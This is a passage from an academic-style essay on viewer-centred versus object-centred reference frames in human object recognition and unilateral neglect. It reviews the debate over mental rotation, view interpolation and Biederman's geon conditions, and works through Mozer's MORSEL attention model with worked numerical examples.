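Tarr and Pinker conclude that people do have an object-based frame, but with only one dimension. It records the order of parts from bottom to top, but not which parts share a side. When recognition depends on two dimensions at once, people have to mentally rotate the shape to a familiar orientation relative to themselves. *Viewer-Centered and Object-Centered Representations in the Recognition of Naturalistic Line Drawings* (1991) confirmed the pattern with drawings of familiar objects.

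This argument is stronger than one based on a slope alone, because the other shapes also needed an axis and showed almost no slowdown. The slowdown for asymmetrical shapes therefore can't be explained just by supposing that people have a full object-based description but take longer to find the axis of a tilted shape. A narrower version of that explanation is still possible. Finding the axis establishes which way is up on the shape, but a two-dimensional frame also needs a consistent way to label the two sides. If the visual system gets those labels by carrying the viewer's left and right round to the shape, that step could take longer for larger tilts. It would be hard to distinguish from mental rotation, as in the dispute over the rotating barbell.

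### Practice and new views

When people know an object from only one orientation, rotating it to the stored view and working out its object-based coordinates can be the same computation. The two accounts' predictions differ when people learn several orientations. A single object-based description should work for every pose, including new ones, whereas a set of stored views should help mainly with poses close to those views.

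*How are three-dimensional objects represented in the brain?* (Bülthoff, Edelman and Tarr, 1994) describes experiments by Tarr and Pinker that used this difference. People learned novel objects from one viewpoint and then practised naming them from a few others. At first, they were slower and less accurate the further an object was turned from the trained view. With long practice, they became about equally fast at all the familiar viewpoints, which either theory can explain. In a final "surprise" phase, they saw the same objects from new viewpoints, and naming times again rose with distance, this time from the *nearest* familiar view. This happened for turns both in the picture plane and in depth.

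These results are among the strongest evidence for stored views. They don't quite exclude object-based storage, because practice could also have taught people quick ways of finding an object's axes from the particular poses they practised, which would help with new poses near those but not with distant ones. But the stored-view theory predicted the pattern, while the object-based theory can explain it only with this extra assumption.

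Bülthoff and Edelman (1992), in *Psychophysical support for a two-dimensional view interpolation theory of object recognition*, tested three theories by varying where new views fell relative to the learned ones. People learned computer-generated objects, such as bent wires, from two groups of views some distance apart around one axis. They then had to recognise the objects from views between the two groups, views beyond them around the same axis, and views around an axis at right angles to it.

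If people align a complete three-dimensional model with the image, they should make similarly few errors on all these new views. If they reconstruct a new view by adding and subtracting the coordinates of stored views, the simplest version of this theory predicts that they will do well between and beyond the trained views, but poorly off their axis. If they interpolate, judging how similar the new view is to the stored ones, they should do best between the trained views, less well beyond them, and worst off the axis. People's errors followed the interpolation pattern.

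That rules out some specific models, which most viewpoint experiments don't do. But the alignment prediction assumes that people built an accurate model of the object from the training views. Someone who had learned an object's depth poorly could store an object-based model that was wrong in exactly the ways the off-axis views revealed.

### Biederman's conditions for invariance

Biederman thought that bent wires were a poor guide to everyday recognition because bent paper clips differ from one another only in their angles, while objects such as a cup and a pail differ in how their parts fit together. In 1993, Biederman and Peter Gerhardstein set three conditions under which recognition should barely depend on viewpoint. The objects must divide into geons, the simple volumes that people can identify from their edges in most views. Each object must have a different structural description from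 the others. The old and new views must also show the same parts in the same relations, so a turn that hides a handle fails this condition.

Biederman and Gerhardstein then replaced the middle segment of each of ten paper clips with a different geon. *Recognizing Depth-Rotated Objects* (Biederman, 2001) reports that people made so many errors with the ordinary clips that their reaction times meant little. With the distinctive parts, the delay from a change in viewpoint fell to the equivalent of mentally rotating the object at 5,000 degrees per second. At that rate a 60-degree turn adds 12 milliseconds, compared with one second at Shepard and Metzler's rate.

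Tarr and Bülthoff objected that people in such an experiment know the small set of objects and can look out for the distinguishing part. Biederman and Moshe Bar responded by testing people on novel two-part objects, and showed each sequence only once so that nobody could predict what would change. The objects in a pair could differ in a part's kind, such as a straight cylinder against a curved one, or in a measurement, such as a part's length or the angle at which it joined the other part. Biederman and Bar made the two sorts of difference equally easy to see when the objects had the same orientation. When the orientations differed, by 57 degrees on average, errors rose by 2 per cent for differences of kind and by 44 per cent for differences of measurement, which put performance on those pairs below chance.

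In *Testing conditions for viewpoint invariance in object recognition* (1997), Hayward and Tarr used qualitatively distinct objects that met all three of Biederman's conditions, but people still became steadily slower and less accurate as the change of viewpoint grew. Tarr, Williams and colleagues found in *Three-dimensional object recognition is viewpoint dependent* (1998) that changing the viewpoint impaired recognition even of single geons.

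Biederman replied that the way the experiments presented the pictures exaggerated the disadvantage of rotating an object. In a matching task, an unrotated "same" object appears exactly where the first picture was, so nothing on the screen changes. People can answer "same" from this lack of change alone, which makes their responses on unrotated trials artificially fast. When Biederman and Bar shifted the second picture sideways on every trial, most of the apparent disadvantage disappeared. This is a good objection to the matching results, but Hayward and Tarr also found the disadvantage when people named objects, where there is no earlier picture to compare. Biederman has to explain those results differently, by arguing that the distinguishing parts were hard to make out in some views.

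The two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests. Biederman accepts that recognition is slightly worse from new viewpoints even when objects have distinctive parts, and that an object needs different structural descriptions for views that show different parts. Biederman therefore writes that all theories are view-based, and that "view-based" names an effect, not a theory of representation, which seems right. The experiments on distinctive parts show that people rely heavily on edge properties that rotation doesn't change. They provide little evidence about coordinates, because a person who notices a curved cylinder can tell the object from the others without recording where the cylinder is in any frame of reference.

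### Viewpoint costs without stored views

Finding an object's axes can take time, as with Marr and Nishihara's horse seen head-on, and some newer experiments suggest that axes matter to people too. *The roles of symmetry and elongation in developing reference frames* (2024) used novel objects and controlled how often each orientation appeared. If people had only stored the views they saw, equal exposure should have made them equally good at all orientations. Instead, people had a preferred orientation that depended on the object's symmetry and elongation. A system that has to line up an object's axes can explain this preference.

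How much an unusual viewpoint impairs recognition also depends on factors unrelated to how memory stores the object. *Viewpoint dependence and scene context effects generalize to depth rotated three-dimensional objects* (2023) found that people recognised everyday objects in an average of 558 milliseconds from typical viewpoints and 645 from unusual ones. Putting the object in a fitting scene greatly reduced the loss of accuracy from an unusual viewpoint, but not the delay. Showing a kettle in a kitchen doesn't change the format in which someone has stored the kettle, so part of the loss of accuracy must depend on how much other information is available when they decide.

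A slow response may reflect a process other than recognition. Harris (2024), in *Interpreting the orientation of objects*, reviews cases of patients who can recognise objects in many orientations but can't tell how the objects are oriented, usually after damage to the right parietal lobe. Healthy people who see an object briefly also identify it quickly in any orientation, but need more time and attention to judge its orientation. If people also judge orientation during a naming task, the extra time they take at new viewpoints will overstate how much recognition depends on viewpoint.

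Bülthoff and colleagues proposed measuring errors as well as response times. They argued that people who store three-dimensional models of objects should make few errors from any informative view, even if they take longer to align the model after larger turns. People who store two-dimensional views should make more errors, and perhaps respond more slowly, as the new view gets further from the stored ones. Response times alone can't distinguish the two accounts, because either kind of system could compensate for a turn gradually or in one step. But the prediction of few errors with three-dimensional models assumes that people can also reliably find an object's pose from unusual views.

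### Near-invariance from four stored views

The opposite possibility, invariant behaviour from viewer-based storage, exists as a working model. In 1990 Tomaso Poggio and Shimon Edelman proposed a small network that learns to recognise one object from a few example views. Logothetis, Vetter and colleagues (1994), in *View-based Models of 3D Object Recognition and Class-specific Invariances*, demonstrate it on bent paper clips. In its simplest form the network computes

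f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ exp(−‖x − tᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Here x is the input, a list of the horizontal and vertical positions of the clip's corners in the image. Each tᵢ is a stored view in the same format and belongs to one unit of the network. The unit measures the distance ‖x − tᵢ‖ between the input and its stored view, and the exponential turns this distance into a similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the views diverge, at a rate that depends on σ. The network multiplies each similarity by a weight cᵢ, which it learned from examples of the right clip and of similar wrong ones, and adds up the results to get a total that is high when it recognises the input as the right clip.

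Suppose, to make the arithmetic easy, that the four stored views show an object at 0, 60, 120 and 180 degrees, that all the weights are 1, and that the similarity of two views d degrees apart is exp(−(d/60)²). The units then respond like this:

| View shown | 0° unit | 60° unit | 120° unit | 180° unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° (stored) | 0.368 | 1.000 | 0.368 | 0.018 | 1.75 |
| 90° (new, between stored views) | 0.105 | 0.779 | 0.779 | 0.105 | 1.77 |
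| 240° (new, beyond stored views) | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.368 | 0.40 |

No unit matches the 90-degree view perfectly, but two match it fairly well, and the total is almost the same as for a stored view. If the readout outputs "yes" whenever the total exceeds 1, the network recognises the object at every angle from 0 to 180 degrees. An experimenter who tested only this range and recorded only these outputs would find perfect invariance and, by the usual rule, infer an object-based representation. Testing at 240 degrees would reveal that the network relies on stored views, so Bülthoff and Edelman's choice of test views matters.

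Logothetis and colleagues' network also needed only four training views. Each of its four units responded strongly to views near its own and weakly, on average, to 300 other paper clips. The units' total response was nearly the same across the views they tested, and still distinguished the right clip from the others. They say the distinction between view-based and object-centred models "makes little sense from an information processing perspective", because a very small number of views contains full information about an object's visible structure. Their model is view-based in its format, because its units are tuned to views and it has no explicit three-dimensional structure.

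The network receives the corners in a fixed order, so some other process must already have identified each corner. Biederman objects that the model doesn't specify how, and Logothetis and colleagues agree that lists of corner positions are biologically implausible. This makes the network a weak theory of human vision, but one system that stores views and behaves almost invariantly is enough to support the point about inference.

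### A model that rotates in jumps

In *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) built a neural network that does Shepard and Metzler's task partly by rotating. They first ran the task in virtual reality with 19 people, and excluded four for atypical behaviour. The two cube arms differed by 0, 60, 120 or 180 degrees around a vertical axis. In one version, people only looked and answered. In the other, they could turn one of the arms with a thumbstick, but it vanished while it turned, so they couldn't watch for a match.

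People made an average of 1.05 turns before answering, and the average turn covered 73 degrees. They usually stopped within 45 degrees of a match, without lining the arms up exactly. They then answered about as quickly as they did when the arms had started in the same orientation. Khazoum and colleagues infer that people compare rough symbolic descriptions that stay the same within a quarter turn.

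Khazoum and colleagues also argue against the idea that people rotate mental images continuously at a fixed speed. At 60 degrees per second, a 180-degree turn should take three seconds. Response times instead varied widely at every angle, and some correct answers at large angles came sooner than that speed would allow. They found similar variation in another group's public data. They take this variation, along with the large thumbstick turns, as evidence that people can jump between orientations. The results are good evidence against a fixed speed but weaker evidence against continuous rotation, since a continuous process whose speed changed from trial to trial would also produce variable times, and people may turn an object with a thumbstick differently from how they turn it in their imagination. Khazoum and colleagues accept that people can rotate images continuously, at least in some tasks.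 They cite experiments by Lynn Cooper in which people imagined a shape turning and responded fastest when a test shape appeared at the orientation they should have reached by then.

Their model has three parts. An encoder turns each picture into an equivariant three-dimensional grid of activations, which researchers can rotate like an object. A second network converts the grid into a list of nine steps from cube to cube, each labelled up, down, back, forward, left or right. A third compares the lists for the two pictures and gives one of five outputs: same, mirror image, quarter turn clockwise, quarter turn anticlockwise, or half turn. If the output is a turn, the model rotates one grid, produces a new list, and compares again.

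On shapes it had not seen in training, the model was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for people who couldn't use the thumbstick and 95 per cent for those who could. The model made an average of 0 turns at 0 degrees, 0.71 at 60 degrees, and 1.03 at both 120 and 180 degrees. These averages follow from the quarter-turn descriptions. An arm that starts at a random angle and is rotated by 60 degrees has a 60/90, or 0.67, chance of crossing into another quarter. A rotation of 120 or 180 degrees always moves it into another quarter, and one action can then undo the change.

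If every action takes the same time, the model explains why people are slower at 60 degrees than at 0, and slower again at 120. It can't explain the further increase at 180 degrees that Shepard and Metzler found. Khazoum and colleagues suggest that larger turns may take the brain longer, but then response time would again depend partly on angle, which the jumps were meant to replace. People who made more turns at a given angle also didn't reliably take longer, which is some evidence against the idea that response time reflects the number of actions.

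The model's format fits neither side of the older debate. Its lists of steps are structural descriptions, because they spell out how the cubes connect, but "left" and "forward" refer to the viewer, so the same arm gets a different list in each quarter. Khazoum and colleagues also trained a version of the third network to answer only "same" or "mirror image", with no option to turn anything. It received the same kind of lists from the same first two networks and was right 97 per cent of the time. Both versions use the same representations of the objects, but the full model's behaviour depends on angle because it sometimes needs an extra turn, which the second version never makes.

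## A viewer-based attention model that reproduces object-based neglect

A network that stores four views of a paper clip can recognise it from almost any angle, although everything it stores is viewer-based. *Frames of reference in unilateral neglect and visual perception* (Mozer, 2002) reports a similar result for neglect. Mozer damaged a computer model of attention that had only viewer-based coordinates, then gave it simplified versions of the displays that neglect patients had seen. The model's attention failed in much the same pattern as the patients', even with the rotating barbell, which a simple gradient of attention can't explain.

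Mozer offers the simulations as proof that object-based effects in neglect don't require an object-based frame. Mozer also concludes that ordinary vision doesn't need object-based frames, but the simulations give much weaker support for this broader claim.

### A grid with three rules

The model is the attentional part of MORSEL, a larger model of vision that Mozer published in 1991. In MORSEL, an image first activates a grid of simple detectors, which respond to line segments at four orientations and to the ends of lines. A recognition network then identifies the shapes present. A second grid, with one cell for each location on the first, controls how much of the image reaches that network. The more active a cell is, the more likely the network is to detect the features at that location, though features elsewhere can still get through.

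Both grids are viewer-based. If a mug moves to the left, it activates cells further to the left, and no cell stands for the mug's handle or the mug's own left side. Mozer doesn't specify whether the grids move with the eyes, the head or the trunk, because the experiments kept all three lined up.

Three rules govern activity on the attention grid. Cells become active where features lie, active cells support their neighbours, and cells below the average lose activity. Mozer combines the rules in one equation, which the model applies to every cell at once, again and again:

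a′ = f( a + input + μ Σ(aₙ − a) − θ(ā − a) )

Here a is the cell's current activity and a′ is its activity after the update. The sum is over the eight surrounding cells, with activities aₙ, and ā is a discounted average for the whole grid. f sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. Mozer set μ to 1/8 and θ to 1/2 in all the simulations.

The neighbour term pulls a cell's activity towards that of the cells around it. With eight neighbours and a weight of 1/8, this term alone would replace the cell's activity with the neighbours' average. At each update, the last term increases the cell's distance from the whole grid's average, ā, by half, so cells above ā gain activity and cells below it lose some.

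The average covers only the active cells, meaning those with activity above zero:

ā = (γ / n) × (total activity)

where n is the number of active cells and γ, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1. If empty cells counted too, suppression would grow with the total activity, and attention would always settle on a region of about the same size. Leaving them out allows the model to attend to large or small things. A discount below 1 makes the competition gentler, because cells slightly below the true average can then survive.

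To simulate damage to the right side of the brain, Mozer weakened the connections from the feature detectors to the attention grid. At each update, a feature either gets through or doesn't, and in the intact model its chance of getting through is 0.90 everywhere. In the damaged model, the chance is 0.30 at the left edge and rises linearly to 0.90 five-sixths of the way across, then stays there. On the usual 36-by-36 grid, the rise is 0.02 per column. The damage does not affect the recognition network, so the model could still identify something on the left if its attention reached it. Mozer took the idea of a gradient from earlier theories of neglect, and Pouget and Sejnowski's model of parietal neurons suggests how a one-sided lesion could produce one.

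Most of the patient experiments measured reaction times, so the model also needs a measure of response speed. Mozer assumed that people respond faster when the cells at the target's location are more active, and usually averaged this activity over the first 20 updates after the target appeared. Mozer didn't run the recognition network in these simulations, but in earlier work its output had risen and fallen with attention to the target.

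### Why position within an object matters

A simple example shows how a viewer-based grid can produce an effect of position within an object. Suppose an object covers four neighbouring cells, only these cells count, and the damage makes the input rise by 0.02 per cell from left to right. This gradient is steeper than Mozer's, to make the effect easy to see. In the first display the inputs are 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 and 0.11. In the second display the object is two cells further right, so its inputs are 0.09, 0.11, 0.13 and 0.15.

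The cell with input 0.09 is at the same place relative to the viewer in both displays. It holds the object's third part from the left in the first display and its leftmost part in the second.

Let γ be 1 and start every cell at 0. After one update, each cell's activity equals its input. In the first display, the average is then 0.08, and the 0.09 cell has neighbours at 0.07 and 0.11, whose differences from it cancel out. Its next value is

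0.09 + 0.09 + 0 − ½(0.08 − 0.09) = 0.185

In the second display, the average is 0.12 and the cell has only one neighbour, at 0.11. Its next value is

0.09 + 0.09 + ⅛(0.11 − 0.09) − ½(0.12 − 0.09) = 0.1675

The gap then widens quickly:

| Updates | 0.09 cell, first display | Average of active cells, first display | 0.09 cell, second display | Average of active cells, second display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
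| 1 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In the first display, the cell starts above the average and reaches 0.99 after nine updates. In the second, it starts below the average, falls further behind as the other cells grow, and reaches zero at the eighth update. Its mean activity over 20 updates is 0.67 in the first display and 0.07 in the second. By Mozer's readout, a patient would respond much more slowly to a target in this cell when it was at the object's left end, even though the target would provide the same input from the same position relative to the viewer.

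The cell's success in the first display is temporary, because once only that cell and its right-hand neighbour are active, it loses 0.035 per update and would reach zero at the 38th. The comparison still holds over 40 updates, with means of 0.46 and 0.03. The discount matters more, since with γ at 0.75 the means over 20 updates are 0.83 and 0.73. The leftmost position is still worse, but the gap is only about a sixth as large.

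Arguin and Bub's rows of one letter and three circles are a larger version of this example. Mozer ran each of their 32 arrangements 14 times on a wider grid. In the damaged model, activity at the letter was lower the further left the letter was, both in the row and on the grid, and neither effect changed the size of the other. The intact model showed neither effect, because the two ends of the row received equally strong input.

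### The barbell

Relative position can't explain the barbell results, because the end that patients neglect after the rotation is on their right. Mozer showed the damaged model a horizontal barbell for 50 updates, turned it through 180 degrees over the next 400, and then measured activity at the disks, the two circles at its ends. When there was no rotation, the barbell stayed still for 200 updates. The averages over 200 trials were:

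| Display | Movement | Activity on the viewer's left disk | Activity on the viewer's right disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disks joined by a bar | Rotated | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Disks joined by a bar | Still | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Separate disks | Rotated | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Separate disks | Still | 0.00 | 0.99 |

With the bar, rotation increased activity on the left and almost eliminated it on the right, matching the patients' faster responses on the left and slower ones on the right. Without the bar, rotation made little difference, as in the patients. In the intact model, both disks had an activity of 0.99 throughout.

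The model's effects match the patients' in direction, but their sizes mean little. Mozer at first assumes that reaction time is inversely proportional to activity. Zero activity would then mean that the patient never responded, but the patients did respond to spots on the left of a stationary barbell, only slowly. Mozer adds that any conversion in which more activity means a faster response would give the same pattern, so only the order of the conditions can be compared. That order fits some patients better than others. After rotation, the model favours the left disk, whereas three of Tipper and Behrmann's seven patients were still slower on the left.

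Attention ends up on the left in the model because it follows a disk there. When the barbell appears, its right half provides the stronger input, so the model selects that half. As the barbell starts to turn, the active region shrinks to the disk on the right. At each update, this disk moves onto cells next to ones that are already active. These neighbours support the new cells, so the activity follows the disk with a slight lag. When the disk reaches the viewer's left, its input is weak and the other disk's is stronger, but attention stays on it because its neighbours are active and the cells around the other disk are not. Mozer uses the term "hysteresis" for this dependence on the grid's earlier state.

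The activity moves across the grid without any eye movement, so Tipper and Behrmann's evidence against eye movements doesn't rule out this explanation. A verbal version would still have a problem with the separate disks, because if attention simply follows whatever it has selected, it should follow a disk whether or not a bar is attached.

In the simulation, attention follows the separate disk at first. After the disks cross the midline, the one on the right receives more and more input until both are briefly active, and then competition suppresses the one on the left. When a bar connects the disks, the left one stays active. Features in the short stretch where the bar meets the disk, which Mozer calls the neck, keep nearby cells active, and those cells support the disk. Mozer gave the model no rule for telling one object from two and didn't expect it to treat the displays differently.

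Mozer tried eight versions of the barbell, varying the disks' shape and size and the bar's thickness, and attention followed the disk in all of them, even when the bar had a gap in the middle. This suggests that the bar matters in the model because it gives each disk a neck, and that it doesn't have to connect the disks. If the bar is very faint, however, it provides too little input, and the model treats the barbell like two separate disks. Mozer argues that the input represents the response of feature detectors, and that even a thin, faint line could activate edge detectors strongly.

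After the rotation, the display differs from the stationary condition only in the colours of the disks, but the pattern of activity on the grid is different. Someone who could see the grid could tell whether the barbell had turned. The model therefore contains some information about the object's history, and its responses depend on that information, but it holds it only as activity at viewer-based locations. This difference between content and format makes the behavioural inference difficult.

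### Neglect in two frames at once

Behrmann and Tipper's version with stationary squares, in which patients showed viewer-based and object-based neglect in the same display, seems even harder to explain with one frame. Mozer turned the barbell from 30 to 150 degrees for this simulation and measured activity at all four shapes:

| Barbell | Left disk | Right disk | Left square | Right square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
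| Rotated | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Still | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.91 |

The damaged model shows both kinds of neglect. At first, one patch of activity covers the right disk and the right square. As the disk moves away, the patch stretches and then splits, with one half staying on the square and the other following the disk. Most other models of attention use a winner-take-all rule, which would eliminate one half. In Mozer's model, cells lose activity only if their activity is below the average. The cells in both halves are almost fully active, so neither half suppresses the other.

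Mozer finds this explanation unsatisfying, since the first patch covers two different objects only because they are close together. People also group things by similarity and by whether their edges form a smooth contour, and the model has no such rules. Mozer suggests adding them by strengthening the links between cells with similar features or cells on the same contour. The damaged model should then select either part of the barbell or the right square on each trial, so the two kinds of neglect would occur on different trials and both would appear in the averages. The patient data can't distinguish this explanation from the first, because each trial had only one target.

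The patients' neglect was stronger for whichever shapes contained the target more often. To simulate this, Mozer multiplied the chance of transmitting the squares' features by 1.2 when targets were more common on the squares, and by 0.8 when they were more common on the disks. When the barbell rotated, the right square's activity was 0.99 in the first case and 0.78 in the second, while the left square's was 0.00 in both. Rotation lowered the right disk's activity by 0.68 in the first case and by 0.89 in the second.

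These changes match the patients' results, but they are weaker evidence than the rest because Mozer added the adjustment for this experiment and its effect on the squares is almost automatic. The stronger effect on the disks is less obvious, since Mozer didn't change their input.

### Cues, tilted shapes and triangles

The remaining experiments used stationary displays. In the study by Pavlovskaya and colleagues, healthy people identified a briefly shown shape best if a cue had appeared at its centre of mass. Patients with neglect did better when the cue was to the left of the centre. One explanation is that the visual system uses the centre as the origin of an object-based frame, that neglect shifts this origin to the right, and that a cue on the left shifts it back.

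In Mozer's simulation, the cue only activates the cells beneath it. When the shape appears, activity spreads outward from those cells. The intact model did equally well with left and right cues, and best with a central cue, because the activity then had the same distance to cover on each side. In the damaged model, activity spreads more easily to the right, where the input is stronger. That model did best with a left cue, because activity then started on the slower side, and worst with a right cue.

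For Driver and Halligan's tilted shapes, Mozer found that activity at the small detail the patient had to notice averaged 0.57 when the detail was on the shape's left and 0.67 when it was on the right. At any given height, the right edge of a tilted shape is still further to the viewer's right than the left edge, so it receives more input. Cells along the right edge then strengthen one another's activity and suppress the cells on the left.

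In the model, the viewer's side had a much larger effect than the shape's side, with an activity of 0.43 for details on the viewer's left and 0.80 for those on the right. In Driver and Halligan's patient, the shape's side had the larger effect. The conditions in which the two frames conflict are the most informative. The patient made 23 errors in 32 trials when the detail was on the shape's left and the viewer's right, and 14 in 32 when it was on the shape's right and the viewer's left. The model showed the reverse order, with average activity 0.27 higher in the condition that the patient found harder.

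Mozer replies that one simulated lesion shouldn't be expected to match one patient exactly, and that Driver and Halligan didn't report whether this difference was significant. A chi-squared test on the two error counts gives p = .02 if the trials were independent, so the difference probably wasn't due to chance. The first reply is better, since patients vary widely in how much each frame seems to matter. But Mozer doesn't report a lesion that produces this patient's order, so the simulation explains why the shape's side matters at all, but not why it mattered more for this patient.

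Relative position can't explain Driver and colleagues' result with the row of triangles, because the gap has the same number of triangles to its left and right in both displays. Even so, the model's activity at the edge with the gap was 0.52 when the edge was on the left of the row's axis and 0.66 when it was on the right. The model selects the triangles at the right-hand end, and activity spreads from them to nearby cells. The edge with the gap is closer to those triangles when it is on the right of the axis, so it receives more activity even though the model never computes an axis.

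In an unpublished follow-up by Driver and Baylis, long isosceles triangles surrounded an equilateral one. Here the spreading-activity explanation predicts the wrong result. When the gap is on the *left* of the axis, the triangle nearest it is on the stronger side, so patients should do better, but they did worse. Mozer expected the model to fail, but its activity at the critical edge was 0.719 with the gap on the left of the axis and 0.742 with it on the right. This difference was small but reliable, and in the same direction as the patients' results.

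Mozer traced much of the result to the layout. In the display with the gap on the right of the axis, Mozer had placed the isosceles triangles slightly further left to keep the gaps between triangles equal. This weakened their input, so they competed less with the equilateral triangle. Mozer then moved the triangles further apart and got the same result, as this explanation predicts, because competition in the model doesn't depend on distance. The triangles' tips and bases also lay in different places in the two displays, which could have affected the competition even without the offset.

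The result is more useful as a warning than as a match to Driver and Baylis's finding, since the difference is only 0.023 and they gave no figures to compare it with. Mozer had built the model and knew these displays in detail, but he predicted the wrong direction. An experimenter who reasons that a viewer-based system couldn't produce some pattern can make the same mistake.

### From a possible explanation to a likely one

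Behrmann and Tipper wrote in 1999 that only the use of particular reference frames could explain their results. Driver and colleagues thought that purely viewer-based neglect couldn't explain theirs. One working viewer-based model that produces the results is enough to refute such claims, even if it doesn't resemble the brain. Mozer makes the same point and adds that the model would be an existence proof even if nobody could understand how it worked.

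An existence proof doesn't show that patients' attention works this way, but Mozer argues that a fairly simple model could not keep explaining new data "were it not in some basic sense correct". Mozer had designed MORSEL mainly to explain how people perceive several shapes at once, and had already used the damaged version to simulate reading errors and the way patients misjudge the middle of a line. Although the patient experiments came first, Mozer counts the new results as predictions because the model wasn't designed to fit them and couldn't have fitted just any outcome.

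The model was not entirely fixed, because Mozer chose its selectivity setting separately for each task. This setting, which determines the discount γ from the amount of input in the display, had been constant in Mozer's earlier work. Here it was 240 for the barbell and the tilted shapes, 220 for the barbell with squares, 110 for the letter rows, 650 for the cues and 70 for the row of triangles. If the setting is too high, the model selects everything, and if it is too low, all activity dies out. Mozer says the aim was to get sensible behaviour, not to fit the patients' data, and reports that the direction of the results was robust to the choice. In the four-cell example, too, changing γ greatly reduced the effect but did not reverse it. The results therefore support the model's predictions about which condition is worse, but give very little support to its predictions about the size of any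 difference.

Mozer's broader conclusion rests on parsimony. Viewer-based frames certainly exist, because vision starts at the retina. Mozer argues that if they can also explain neglect, there is less reason to assume object-based frames, and theories of recognition that rely on object-based frames lose some of their main support. Mozer accepts that people can construct object-based representations when a task requires it, but doubts that ordinary vision does so.

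The weakest step in the argument is the one from attention to recognition. The simulations used only the attention grid, which controls what the recognition network receives, so every number above would be the same if MORSEL's recognition network were replaced with one that converts everything into object-based coordinates. Given the simulations, these neglect results no longer count as evidence for object-based recognition, but the simulations aren't evidence against it.

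### Results the model doesn't explain

N.G. made errors at the ends of words, even in mirror writing, which is hard to explain with a map of the visual field. Mozer replies that the brain may have specialised representations for words. N.G. also neglected the same end of letter strings that were heard rather than seen, which fits damage to stored spelling better than damage to vision.

J.R., who missed words on the right of a page but letters on the left of each word, is harder for the model to explain. Mozer suggests that J.R. may have had trouble directing eye movements to the right, which would affect reading a whole page more than reading a single word. That may be true, but this explanation adds a second deficit that the model doesn't include.

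Mozer also offers a viewer-based explanation for why patients neglected the colours on the left side of asymmetrical letters even when the letters were turned. Such letters tend to have more complex structure on their right, which could attract attention wherever that side is. Experimenters could test this explanation with characters that are more complex on the left.

Young's patient poses a different difficulty for the model. The patient was poor at identifying the left half of a face even when the face was upside down and that half was on the viewer's right. The damaged model should favour whatever is on that side, and it has no mechanism for mentally turning the face upright.

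Some patients neglect the left half of each object in a horizontal row. Deco and Rolls (2002), in *Object-based visual neglect*, set out to explain this pattern with a different model. It is hard to see how Mozer's model could produce it in one step. Patients attend to the right half of an object on the far left and miss the left half of one on the far right, even when the half they attend to has weaker input. Competition in Mozer's model compares every active cell with the same average, so it should tend to favour whole objects on the right. The model could produce the pattern if it attended to one object at a time. MORSEL allows higher stages to direct attention in this way, but Mozer hardly used this feature in these simulations.

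### Tests that could separate the accounts

Mozer proposes testing the model on several displays where its behaviour is unusual. The simplest is the barbell with a gap in the middle of its bar. In the model, attention still follows the disk, because each disk keeps its neck. If the effect instead depends on patients seeing a single object, the gap should abolish it, as removing the bar did. But people may see the two aligned stubs as one interrupted bar, and then both accounts predict the same result. An experimenter would therefore have to establish separately whether patients saw one object or two.

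In the model, activity on the disk at the viewer's left is also lopsided after the barbell has finished rotating, and Mozer suggests that patients might respond faster to a target on the right side of this disk than on its left. A gradient that rotated with the barbell would predict the opposite, because the barbell's own right end is now the leftmost point on the screen. The result would be harder to interpret if patients also have viewer-based neglect, which favours the right side of the disk too. A faster response on the left side would be more informative, since the model gives no reason to expect it.

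When separate disks rotate, both are briefly active before the one on the right wins. The third prediction is that reaction times should be about the same for a target on either disk if it appears then. That moment would be hard to find, because the simulations don't establish how long an update lasts in a patient's brain.

Mozer was testing patients on displays with conflicting predictions when the paper appeared. Mozer argues that even if the model failed, its alternative explanations of the earlier experiments could still be correct. That is a fair defence of the existence proof, but a failure would weaken the claim that the model is basically right about human attention.

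More than a decade later, Li, Karnath and Rorden (2014) agreed in *Egocentric representations of space co-exist with allocentric representations* that the stimuli in earlier clinical studies couldn't show whether people encode objects only relative to themselves or also in an object-centred frame. They still concluded from neglect that both kinds of representation exist. Better stimuli can remove a known confound, such as an object's left side also being further to the viewer's left. Mozer's work with the isosceles triangles suggests also running such stimuli through a viewer-based model, because some confounds become visible only when competition across the whole display is simulated.

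## Other models of neglect, with and without object-based frames

Mozer's simulations leave open whether the brain also contains an object-based map. Recordings from single neurons should reveal such a map more directly than patients' errors do, and in 1995 Olson and Gettner seemed to have found one this way in monkeys.

The monkeys had learned to make a saccade, a quick jump of the eyes, to one end of a bar. A small sample bar flashed first, with one end highlighted. After a delay, the target bar appeared in one of three places, and the monkey had to look at the matching end. Because the bar's position varied, the same eye movement could land on its left end on one trial and its right end on another.

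Many neurons in the supplementary eye field, a frontal region that helps control eye movements, fired more before saccades to one end of a bar, whatever the saccade's direction. One neuron fired before a saccade up and to the right if it led to the bar's left end, but not if the same saccade led to the right end. A neuron with an ordinary eye-centred receptive field, which responds to one location relative to where the eyes are pointing, should fire equally before both saccades. A neuron whose receptive field is defined relative to the bar would fire differently before each, and an object-based map would consist of such neurons.

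### Scaling an eye-centred response

In 1997, Deneve and Pouget, in *Neural Basis of Object-Centered Representations*, offered another explanation. They built a network that can look at the left or right end of a bar at any position, size or orientation, although none of its units has a receptive field attached to the bar. A small triangle on top of the bar shows which way up it is. The network works in four steps:

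1. A grid of 10 by 10 units registers where there are features in the image.
2. Four maps pick out the bar's right, left, top and bottom edges as the viewer sees them.
3. Each of these maps feeds four more, which respond best when the bar's orientation is 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The instruction "go to the right" or "go to the left" strengthens some of these 16 maps and inhibits the others.
4. A final map adds up the activity in all 16, and the centre of that activity is where the eyes go.

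The response of a unit at location (i, j) in map k of the third step is a product of three terms:

Bᵢⱼᵏ = Vᵢⱼ × hₖ(θ) × gₖ(C)

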